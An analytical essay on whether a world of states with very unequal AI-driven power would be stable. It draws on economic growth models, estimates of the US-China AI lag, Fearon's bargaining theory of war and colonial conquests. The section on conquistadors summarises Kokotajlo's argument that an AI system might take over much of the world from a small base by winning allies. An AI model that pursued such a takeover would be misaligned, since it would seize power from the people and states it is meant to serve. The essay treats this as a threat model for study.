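# Would a world of states with very unequal AI-driven power be stable?

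## What is an extreme technological gap between states, and what would make such a world stable?

An extreme technological gap between states is one so large that the states behind could not match the leading state in production or in battle, however hard they tried. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in such gaps, chiefly because of two thresholds in its development: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them. A state that had superintelligence well before its rivals could use it to improve its weapons, factories and AI research, which might widen its lead further.

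A leading state is the only state, or one of a few, far ahead in AI and in the military and economic power that comes from it. A lagging state is far behind the leader, with or without nuclear weapons. If the United States were far ahead, Brazil and China would both be lagging states, though China could threaten American cities with nuclear weapons and Brazil could not.

### Size, military effectiveness and speed

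States can differ in economic size, meaning total output, which limits how much a government can spend. They can also differ in military effectiveness, meaning how well their forces would do against a particular opponent, which depends on tactics, organisation, geography and will as well as equipment. The two often go together, but a country might grow its economy tenfold by selling AI services abroad and still own few missiles. A smaller economy might become much stronger militarily, without any increase in output, by finding a way to blind its enemy's radars.

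How fast the gap changes matters separately from its size. If one state has been ten times as strong as its neighbour for a century, both have had time to adjust their borders, alliances and expectations. If the same gap opened in three years and is still widening, the neighbour cannot be sure which demands it will be able to refuse in a year.

The most extreme gap is called a decisive strategic advantage. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a lead sufficient for a state "to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It is more useful to define it slightly less dramatically, as enough superiority for one state to secure the outcomes it wants against all others and to keep that position. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which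 would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might beat a nuclear-armed rival but lose some cities, or the war might divert resources from its own explosive growth.

Researchers dispute whether superintelligence would create even the decisive kind of gap. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance above 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligence alone. He suggests that it might outgrow everyone else, invent wholly new weapons, or undermine its rivals' second-strike capability (their ability to answer a nuclear first strike with unacceptable damage). A reader who had looked into the same question commented under the essay that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably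 give a country that advantage, and drone swarms, for example, have possible defences. Both figures are personal estimates without a formal model, and such wide disagreement between people who have thought about the question is a reason not to rely much on either. Whichever estimate is closer, Delaney's point still holds that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China, since its advantage would depend on how far apart the two countries' capabilities were.

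### How fast a gap could open

Differences in growth rates can quickly produce large differences in size. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every ten years. After five years, the faster one has grown 32-fold and the slower one about 1.4-fold, so the faster one is about 23 times as large. After ten years, it is 512 times as large.

Nothing like this has happened to a national economy. Forethought notes that in recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. They have also grown at broadly similar rates. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

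Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, thinks AGI could break this pattern and let one country outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody. His argument, which he calls speculative, is that a country cannot turn extra output directly into extra workers today, but could once machines can do both mental and physical labour. Extra output would then buy more labour, which would make more output, and the growth rate itself would climb. In the simple equation Davidson uses, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the bigger economy also grows faster. If one country starts at twice the size of another, it will be 11 times the size of the smaller one by the time it has grown tenfold. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it will be about 101 times the size, and the smaller country will not yet have doubled. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect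 AGI to speed up growth much.

That version leaves out trade, which changes the answer considerably. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had the same technology and the rest of the world traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. So a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to pull ahead. Davidson thinks a country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, because a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

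The would-be leader must also be able to withstand a break in trade, because no country makes everything that growth requires. The chip industry alone depends on specialised steps in many different places. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and if its output were doubling every year, it would soon recover. The threat of such a break might be enough to win the leader a trade deal that preserved its path to dominance. Alternatively, the leader could withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

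Copying is the harder obstacle. Followers can buy, steal or imitate what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did with American technology in the twentieth century. Davidson says OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build by publishing a single graph showing that o1 improved with more computation per answer. He expects plenty of copying by default, because AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and human physical labour, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems would instruct German workers in German factories to build new robots, and those robots would then be in Germany, where they could be copied. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group might do so after a coup, or an alliance might do so to outgrow authoritarian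 rivals, but he is unsure about other cases.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought the article conceded too much. Once AI systems do the research, no human employees know the secrets and no human spy can join the laboratory. On that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. This is a good argument about leaks from laboratories, but a weaker one about robots, because customers could take them apart to learn how they work.

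A bloc that succeeded could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later shut out the other 25, and members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off.

Such a lead might also be temporary, because a leader that reaches the limits of technology stops growing and the others catch up. Resources in space could make the leader's advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a state that claimed the rest while far ahead would keep its share of resources after its technological lead had gone.

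The essay shows that peaceful means could produce an extreme gap, given a majority of world output, tolerance for short-term losses, tight internal discipline and effective control over copying. But it sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, so it cannot show that the process would stay peaceful.

### The lead in late 2026

American AI developers lead Chinese ones by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of model capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading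 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag on hacking tasks in July. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may since have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, though from a different set of tests, and in late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that restrictions on chips and on copying could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead put the performance gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a few points on a test can take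 months to gain. All the estimates based on release dates may be too low, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to the American lead for this reason.

The gap in national power that a seven-month lag creates depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose the follower retraces the leader's path exactly, seven months late. If output grows 3 per cent a year, the follower's economy is less than 2 per cent smaller. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is one and a half times as large as the follower's. If output ever doubled every month, it would be 128 times as large. A lag that looks trivial today could therefore become an extreme gap later, even if it stayed at seven months.

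A model also adds little to a country's power until somebody runs it on a large scale and connects it to laboratories, factories and armed forces. The United States and China each have advantages in doing this. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported by ChinaTalk. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But China leads in industrial robot installations, as MeriTalk notes in its account of Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, and robots are one way AI would add to physical output. Overall, China is not yet a lagging state.

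The lag also depends on what governments and companies do. The Institute for Progress calculates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, closes about half of that gap. Anthropic, an American AI company with a commercial interest in the matter, claims that tighter controls on chips and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

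Most states are not building frontier models, so a lag of seven months does not describe their position. The recent models near the top of Epoch's list come from American and Chinese developers. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to a Stanford count reported by MeriTalk. The government of Kenya or Peru can download a good Chinese model that nobody can take back, so it may be only months behind in access to AI. But it is much further behind in the ability to produce AI, or to run enough of it to change an economy or a war. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that policy usually aims to minimise AI's risks while capturing its benefits, and that most countries without their own frontier models are on course for the exact opposite. If an extreme gap emerges, it may well separate two closely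 matched states from nearly everyone else.

### Four things "stable" can mean

People who argue about whether such a world would be stable often mean different things by "stable". They may mean no major war, no annexation, no loss of self-government, or no pressure to change the arrangement.

Territory can change hands without a major war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that threats of force in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell Louisiana. Many governments can also lose control of their own affairs without being annexed. A lagging state might keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations while a foreign government chose its ministers, its laws or the AI systems that ran its administration.

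There is pressure to change the arrangement when a state that could upset it has a reason to try. That state might be a lagging one secretly building weapons to escape its position, or a leading one that is content this year but expects to want more next year. This meaning of stability does not always coincide with the other three. An empire that nobody could ever challenge would be under no such pressure, so it would be very stable in this sense, but it would have become so by abolishing everyone else's self-government. Anyone who hopes for a "stable" world under a decisive strategic advantage should say which of the four meanings they have in mind.

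### Why a gap need not mean war, and what peace would cost the weak

In Fearon's model, now the standard starting point for theories of war, war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils it would end in. A state's superior strength is therefore not enough to explain a war; something must also have kept the two sides from finding a deal.

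In the model, two states dispute a stake of size 1, which might be territory, money or control over policy. The strong side wins a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole stake. Fighting causes losses of *s* to the strong side and *w* to the weak side, each measured as a fraction of what the stake is worth to that side. War is therefore worth *p* − *s* to the strong side and 1 − *p* − *w* to the weak side. The strong side prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *s*. The weak side prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − *p* − *w*, which means the strong side gets less than *p* + *w*. Both sides therefore prefer to settle if the strong side's share is between *p* − *s* and *p* + *w*. The width of this bargaining range is *s* + *w*, the combined losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever war would cause any losses.

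Fearon gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

In an example with an extreme gap, the strong side wins a war with probability 0.95, and the fighting does damage worth 0.02 of the stake to the strong side and 0.30 to the weak side. The strong side will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.02, or 0.93. War is worth 0.05 − 0.30, or −0.25, to the weak side, so it would rather hand over everything than fight. The upper limit on the strong side's share works out at 1.25, but it can't receive more than the whole stake, so peaceful settlements give it between 93 and 100 per cent.

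Once the two sides have settled inside the range, neither has a reason to go to war as long as the gap stays as it is, but the weak side is left with almost nothing. If they had been dividing the stake evenly when the strong side made its technological leap, the strong side would now rather fight than keep the old division, and the weak side could avoid war only by giving up at least another 43 per cent of the stake. The model alone does not determine where in the range they settle, but a state that can credibly threaten war unless it gets everything will get everything.

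Changing the two costs, with *p* held at 0.95, shows what would improve the weak side's position.

| Situation | Cost to strong side (*s*) | Cost to weak side (*w*) | Strong side's share in peace | What the weak side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap victory for the strong side | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.93 to 1 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Weak side cares far more about the stake | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
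| Victory costly for the strong side | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 to 1 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Victory costs as much as the stake is worth | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Determination gets the weak side only a guaranteed 2 per cent here. Raising the strong side's cost helps much more, although it makes better terms possible rather than certain. The model measures costs against the value of the prize, so *s* can be large even when a war would do the strong side little damage, if that side has little to gain. For example, a leading state whose economy doubled every year might not find a neighbour's farmland worth even a small war.

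The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side may enjoy gambling for its own sake, a condition that Fearon thinks nearly all leaders meet, with Hitler as a possible exception. The stake must also be divisible. A throne, for example, is hard to divide, and a dispute over Spain's set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that states can usually achieve the effect of dividing such things through side payments or concessions on other issues. Self-government may be a harder case than he allows, because a government that expects to lose office under the settlement could not benefit from a side payment. He also leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others die in it, though he considers the second group very important in practice.

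Even rational states can fail to reach a deal within the range when each knows things the other does not and has reason to lie about them. In the $100 example, if both parties are sure of winning, each demands at least $80 and no split can satisfy them. An extreme gap should make that mistake rarer, because everyone can see who would win, but the strong side still may not know how much the weak side is willing to suffer. Suppose the strong side demands everything because it believes it faces the state in the table's first row, when it actually faces the one in the second row. For that state, surrender is worth 0 and war is worth 0.02, so it fights, despite a 95 per cent chance of losing. It may well have warned that it would fight, but the strong side could not tell from the warning which state it faced, because a state that meant to give in would have said the same.

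AI may make it harder for states to judge a rival's strength as well as its resolve. Delaney observes that satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run inside them, and that this problem will grow as companies keep their best models to themselves.

Finally, the example assumes that the gap stays constant. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can cause bargaining to fail and lead to war, even when there is a deal that both states would prefer to fighting, because a state that expects to be much stronger next year cannot easily commit to keeping this year's terms.

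## Did large gaps in weaponry lead to conquest in the colonial era?

In the nineteenth century, European armies often had such superior weapons that they could kill opponents from a distance with almost no losses of their own. These wars are a reasonable place to look for what a state far ahead in AI might do. In Fearon's bargaining model, better weapons make conquest more attractive to the strong side by raising its chance of victory and reducing what it loses in winning. Conquest often followed, but in much of the world it came centuries after first contact, and the victor withdrew after one of the most lopsided wars.

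### Three battles in Africa

In 1868 Britain sent about 13,000 soldiers to Ethiopia to free a group of Europeans whom the emperor, Tewodros II, was holding hostage. Tewodros had asked Britain for craftsmen to help him make modern weapons, and he seized the British consul after the government failed to answer. The army marched inland for two months to his fortress at Magdala, 390 miles from the Red Sea. It carried new breech-loading rifles that fired ten rounds a minute instead of three. On 10 April thousands of Ethiopians, most of them with spears, charged the advance guard, and more than 500 of them died in ninety minutes. Three days later the British stormed the fortress and Tewodros shot himself. About 700 Ethiopians and two British soldiers had died in the fighting. Britain won easily but annexed nothing, because it had wanted the hostages and getting them had already cost close to £9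 million.

Thirty years later, at Omdurman, a similar victory did end in conquest. The Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled much of Sudan since 1885, fielded between 35,000 and 50,000 fighters. The British general Herbert Kitchener had 25,800 men, about two thirds of them Egyptian and Sudanese. The Mahdists attacked at dawn on 2 September 1898. Kitchener's artillery opened fire at 2,750 metres, followed by machine guns and rifles as the attackers came closer, and nobody in the first assault got within 50 metres of the British trenches. Later that morning, some 15,000 Mahdists caught a brigade of 3,000 away from the main force, but reinforcements with more machine guns reached it in time. About 12,000 Mahdists died, while Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 382 wounded. Britain and Egypt governed Sudan until 1956.

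Between those two battles, in March 1896, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army near Adwa. Italy claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate, but the Amharic text only allowed the emperor to use Italian diplomats. Emperor Menelik II raised an army of between 73,000 and more than 100,000, most of whom carried modern rifles imported from France and Russia. The Italians attacked with 14,500 to 17,800 men. Many were raw conscripts, their maps were poor, and they carried old rifles because their general wanted to use up old cartridges. Their columns lost touch with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died and nearly 3,900 were captured, while 3,900 to 7,000 Ethiopians died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's sovereignty and did not invade again for almost forty years.

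Ethiopian soldiers went from spears at Magdala to rifles at Adwa in only 28 years. Foreign governments supplied some of the weapons for their own purposes. The departing British army gave arms to a northern prince, Kassai, who used them to defeat a much larger rival force in 1871 and become emperor. Italy promised Menelik military supplies in the treaty that the two countries later fought over.

### How much better did the winning soldiers have to be?

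Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the extent to which better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. Suppose *A* soldiers face *M* soldiers, and every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Each soldier puts enemies out of action at a fixed rate, *a* for the first army and *m* for the second. The first army then loses soldiers at the rate *mM*, and the second at the rate *aA*. As the battle goes on, *aA*² and *mM*² both fall at the same rate, 2*amAM*, so the difference between them never changes. The side that starts with the larger quantity therefore still has soldiers when the other has none.

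Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength grows with the square of its size, because a bigger army fires more shots and also has more men to absorb the enemy's fire. An army outnumbered two to one therefore needs soldiers who are four times as effective to match its enemy.

At Omdurman, the Mahdists outnumbered Kitchener's force 1.94 to 1 if they had 50,000 men, the highest estimate. Kitchener's soldiers then needed to be 1.94², or about 3.8, times as effective as the Mahdists to break even. On the lowest estimate, 35,000, they needed to be only 1.8 times as effective. The battle killed 12,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's men. Under the equations, those deaths imply that his soldiers were about 430 times as effective if they faced 50,000 men, and about 280 times if they faced 35,000. Kitchener's force had eight wounded for every man killed, so counting the wounded on both sides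 as out of action lowers the ratio to between 50 and 85, which is still many times what he needed.

The same calculation also correctly predicts the winner at Adwa. The Italians faced four to seven Ethiopians each, so to win they needed to be 17 to 47 times as effective as the Ethiopians. The deaths suggest that they were perhaps three to ten times as effective, which would have been enough to defeat an army of equal size but not one this large.

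These ratios describe the outcome of an encounter rather than a property of the guns. Lanchester assumed that both sides could hit each other from the start, but a man with a spear has no effect until he is within reach. Lanchester had a different law for hand-to-hand fighting, where one man fights one man and an army's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The Mahdists also attacked in separate bodies across open ground in daylight, which gave the artillery an easy target. A night attack or a retreat into the desert would have produced a different ratio with the same weapons. The equations also leave out panic, supply and surrender, and they start with both armies on the battlefield, whereas Kitchener had needed two years, a flotilla of gunboats and a new railway to get there.

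### Weapons, or allies and money?

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that technology played the leading role in European colonial conquest. Steamboats and quinine allowed Europeans to reach the interior of Africa and Asia, breech-loading rifles and machine guns let them win there, and railways and telegraph cables let them govern. His argument is largely that these tools made conquest cheap. European governments rarely wanted to spend much on colonies, but a few ambitious officers could now attempt conquest with a small force.

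In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman tried to explain Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons. European rulers fought one another almost constantly, taxed heavily to do it, and learned from each war how to make better use of gunpowder in the next. Japan and China did not have the same reasons to keep improving their firearms. Japan was mostly at peace for two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, and China's main enemies were often mounted nomads, against whom early guns were not much use.

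Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) disputes the view that military superiority explains European expansion in the three centuries before 1800. Europeans went overseas in small bands and trading companies, not in the large drilled armies that fought in Europe. In Asia they mostly held ports and sea lanes, which the great land empires did not much care about, and on land they deferred to those empires. The English East India Company fought the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, begged for pardon and paid an indemnity.

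In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald compared nineteenth-century British expansion in India, South Africa and Nigeria. He argues that conquest went best where the invader had ties to local elites whom it could recruit, and where those elites had few ties to one another. The East India Company's earlier victory at Plassey in Bengal, in 1757, shows how this could work. The Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. One of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed beforehand to hold his troops back, in a plot that Bengal's leading bankers supported. Bengal's taxes then helped to pay for the Indian soldiers who conquered much of the rest of the subcontinent, so better guns explain rather little of the victory or the conquests that followed.

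Some of this disagreement arises because the writers cover different periods. Sharman writes about centuries in which European arms were only somewhat better than Asian ones on land, while Headrick's best evidence comes from after 1850, when the gap was enormous. MacDonald covers the later period too, so his work is harder to reconcile with a purely technological explanation. Ethiopia does not settle the matter, because it gained rifles and unity at about the same time, and either might explain why it fared better at Adwa than in 1868. In 1868 most of Tewodros's followers had deserted him and Ethiopian rebels were helping the British. By 1894 even the northern leaders whom Italy had been courting had submitted to Menelik.

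### The conquistadors as a precedent

The Spanish conquests in the Americas seem to show that a few hundred men with better weapons can take over an empire. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that an AI system, or people advised by one, might take over large parts of the world from a very small base. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

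Kokotajlo does not think better weapons were enough for conquest. He thinks 500 local warriors given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese also needed the diplomatic and strategic skill they had acquired in earlier conquests. He warns that he is not a historian and that his three cases prove nothing about AI.

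The usual objection is that smallpox made these conquests possible. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became a civil war. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In comments under a copy of the essay, he points out that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had entered it and fled, that it killed Cortés's local allies too, and that Cortés still had to fight his way back in against a huge army. He argued elsewhere that even after losing 90 per cent of their people, the empires would have been far larger than the forces that beat them. One critic answered that a society which loses nine tenths of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses as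 well. The critic is probably right about Peru, where disease had already split the leadership. The smallpox objection is weaker for Mexico and does not apply to Albuquerque's conquests.

The allies matter more for what the cases can teach. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so at most about one attacker in 80 was Spanish. A large coalition of people who hated Aztec rule defeated the Aztecs, and the Spanish later betrayed their partners and took control. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo comes close to accepting this description. He calls military takeover a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. That is nearer to MacDonald's account than to Headrick's, and it implies that the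 danger from a small advanced group depends heavily on how divided everyone else is.

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he picked only the successes. He sees no long list of comparable failures, because the three conquerors came from one corner of Europe within about thirty years, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

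Better-armed powers also failed in some important cases. In the early 1570s Francisco Barreto led several hundred Portuguese soldiers up the Zambezi towards the gold mines of Mutapa, in what is now Zimbabwe, and disease destroyed the expedition. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor or capital to seize, held off the Spanish for more than two centuries, even though the Spanish had much the same equipment there as in Peru.

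### Why conquest often came so late

Portuguese ships reached West Africa in the fifteenth century, yet Europeans ruled little of the African interior before the 1880s. According to Headrick, Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, 67 per cent in 1878 and 84 per cent in 1914.

Disease explains much of the delay in conquering Africa. Nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836 died in an average year, mostly of fevers, so no government could keep an army there for long. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went up the Niger with a crew who took quinine daily to prevent malaria, and every European aboard survived. Steam also let gunboats carry firepower upriver to places it had never reached before. The extreme gap in weaponry at Omdurman was only a few decades old, because breech-loading rifles came into general use in the 1860s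 and Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in the 1880s.

States also needed a reason to conquer. For a long time European merchants could buy gold, slaves and palm oil on the African coast without governing anyone. In the 1880s, rivalry set off the scramble for Africa, as governments claimed land they had long ignored to keep it from competitors. An AI-driven gap could open without these delays, but a leading state with no rival and little use for its neighbours' land might lack a similar motive.

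Rivalry between colonial powers also helped some weaker states. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central river basin alone. Siam had already made major concessions. In an 1855 treaty with Britain, it accepted limits on its tariffs and gave up its right to try British subjects, and in 1893, with French gunboats at Bangkok, it surrendered its land east of the Mekong. It ceded more territory to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909.

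American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and treaties with the Western powers then took away its control of tariffs and its jurisdiction over foreigners. The Western powers were more interested in China, and the treaties gave their merchants much of what they wanted from Japan without the expense of occupying it. After 1868 a new government brought in conscription, foreign instructors and modern arms. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs by 1911.

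Ethiopia's escape from conquest also depended on competition among the stronger powers. Menelik could buy rifles from France and Russia because neither minded seeing Italy fail. A lagging state might similarly buy arms if two hostile states led in AI and each was willing to arm the other's targets, but it would have no supplier if there were only one leader.

### Unequal wars since 1800

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much more powerful than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its win rate fell steadily over the period.

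| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Each period has so few wars that chance could explain the differences between adjacent rows, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall from 88 to 49 per cent.

In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) attributes the decline to strategy. A strong army wins quickly when the weak side also fights directly, attacking or defending with regular forces, as the Mahdists did at Omdurman. The weak side does better when it answers a direct attack with guerrilla warfare, because it avoids battles it would lose and the delay wears out the stronger country's patience. Mao Zedong's success in China then gave rebels elsewhere a model to copy. But guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to supply them, and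 they leave their families and farms in the enemy's hands. Arreguín-Toft accepts that an invader who shows no restraint can therefore inflict more harm than guerrillas can bear. His theory thus gives a lagging state less reassurance than the table appears to.

These figures are also weaker evidence about technology than they appear to be. Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He requires a ratio of ten to one before halving the strong side's figure to allow for its other commitments. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers meets that standard. The measure leaves out weapons, so the table shows how often big states beat small ones, some of which had modern rifles. He considers the spread of arms to weaker states as one of the rival explanations, along with the rise of nationalism. The kind of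 war also changed. Many wars after 1945 were struggles over decolonisation or interventions on behalf of a local government, in which the strong side had less to gain than a nineteenth-century conqueror did.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found a similar reversal in wars against insurgents. Their *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) attributes it to the strong side's use of vehicles after the First World War, which left armies knowing less about local people. A nineteenth-century army on foot bought or seized its food in villages and picked up information as it did so. A mechanised army brings its own supplies and drives past, so it has more trouble telling insurgents from everyone else and punishes the wrong people. The study covers 286 insurgencies since 1800 and finds that armies with fewer soldiers per vehicle were more likely to lose. It also compares two American divisions in Iraq in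 2003 and 2004, one heavily mechanised and one with far fewer vehicles.

Rich states that fight far from home tend to have the most vehicles, and their opponents have often had foreign backers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the vehicles. Lyall and Wilson try to account for foreign support and occupation, and find that both also raise the chance of defeat. Later evidence is mixed on whether vehicles harm an army's chances by making it harder for soldiers to learn who their enemies are. In *Rage and the Machines?* (2023), Mehrl found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, although an army that cannot identify its enemies might be expected to kill more bystanders. Ryan Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, concluded that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how many vehicles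 they have. If vehicles do leave soldiers with less information, automated surveillance might give an occupier what soldiers once learned on foot.

### How the choice of cases distorts the record

Better-armed forces sometimes lost. At El Obeid in 1883, the Mahdi's followers destroyed an Egyptian army under a British general, William Hicks, and in 1885 they took Khartoum and killed its defenders. In 1879, a Zulu army armed mostly with spears killed more than 1,300 British and allied soldiers at Isandlwana. Judging modern rifles only by the more famous battle of Omdurman would therefore greatly overstate their value. But Britain beat the Zulus within the year and later returned to Sudan with a bigger army. A stronger state could often lose a battle and try again, while its opponent might not survive one defeat. That advantage came from wealth and organisation as much as from guns.

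Statistics on wars are biased in the other direction. Arreguín-Toft counts only conflicts with about 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes victories with as few deaths as Magdala. The data also omit rulers who saw that they would lose and signed a treaty without fighting, and in Fearon's model superior arms work best in those cases. The wars that remain disproportionately involve a weaker side that had some reason to think it could hold out. Strong states could win a falling share of such wars and still get most of what they want from everyone else.

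The colonial record therefore suggests that when only one side had modern firearms, it usually won the pitched battles its opponents were willing to fight, and so could conquer territory with few resources. Whether it did so depended on whether it wanted the territory, could find local partners, and faced a rival power that was arming or shielding the other side.

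## Would AI make conquest easy, and would it pay?

A conqueror has to defeat the defending army, hold the territory, and get more out of it than the war and occupation cost. Colonial armies with machine guns usually won the fighting, but they relied heavily on local people to hold the territory and profit from it. AI might help a leading state with all three tasks, but the state that could conquer most easily might also have the least to gain.

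### Defeating the army

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects even very capable AI to face the ordinary difficulties of winning wars. He considers the value of better decisions separately from that of faster ones. He argues that better decisions help less than one might think, because a competent enemy varies its behaviour so that no single plan is sure to beat it. In 1940 Germany defeated France by attacking through the Ardennes forest, but if French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified that plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. Defenders can also spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, while an attacker who gathers enough forces to break through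 is an easy target.

Speed might matter more. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms acting faster than people can think might overwhelm local defences. But he points out that each new weapon in Ukraine has prompted countermeasures, from jamming to netting, and that no machine survives long on such a battlefield. An army run by AGI could therefore advance only as fast as its factories replaced its losses.

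That limit matters less the faster a state's factories can build robots, and it would hardly matter to a state whose robot production doubled every year. Weisiger also concedes that AI would widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, which was already large when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. His argument is therefore much more reassuring about a war between the United States and China than about a war between either of them and a country with an ordinary army.

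The same limitation applies to a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) examine how AI might affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. They recommend that American forces rely more on large numbers, deception, local initiative and resilient networks.

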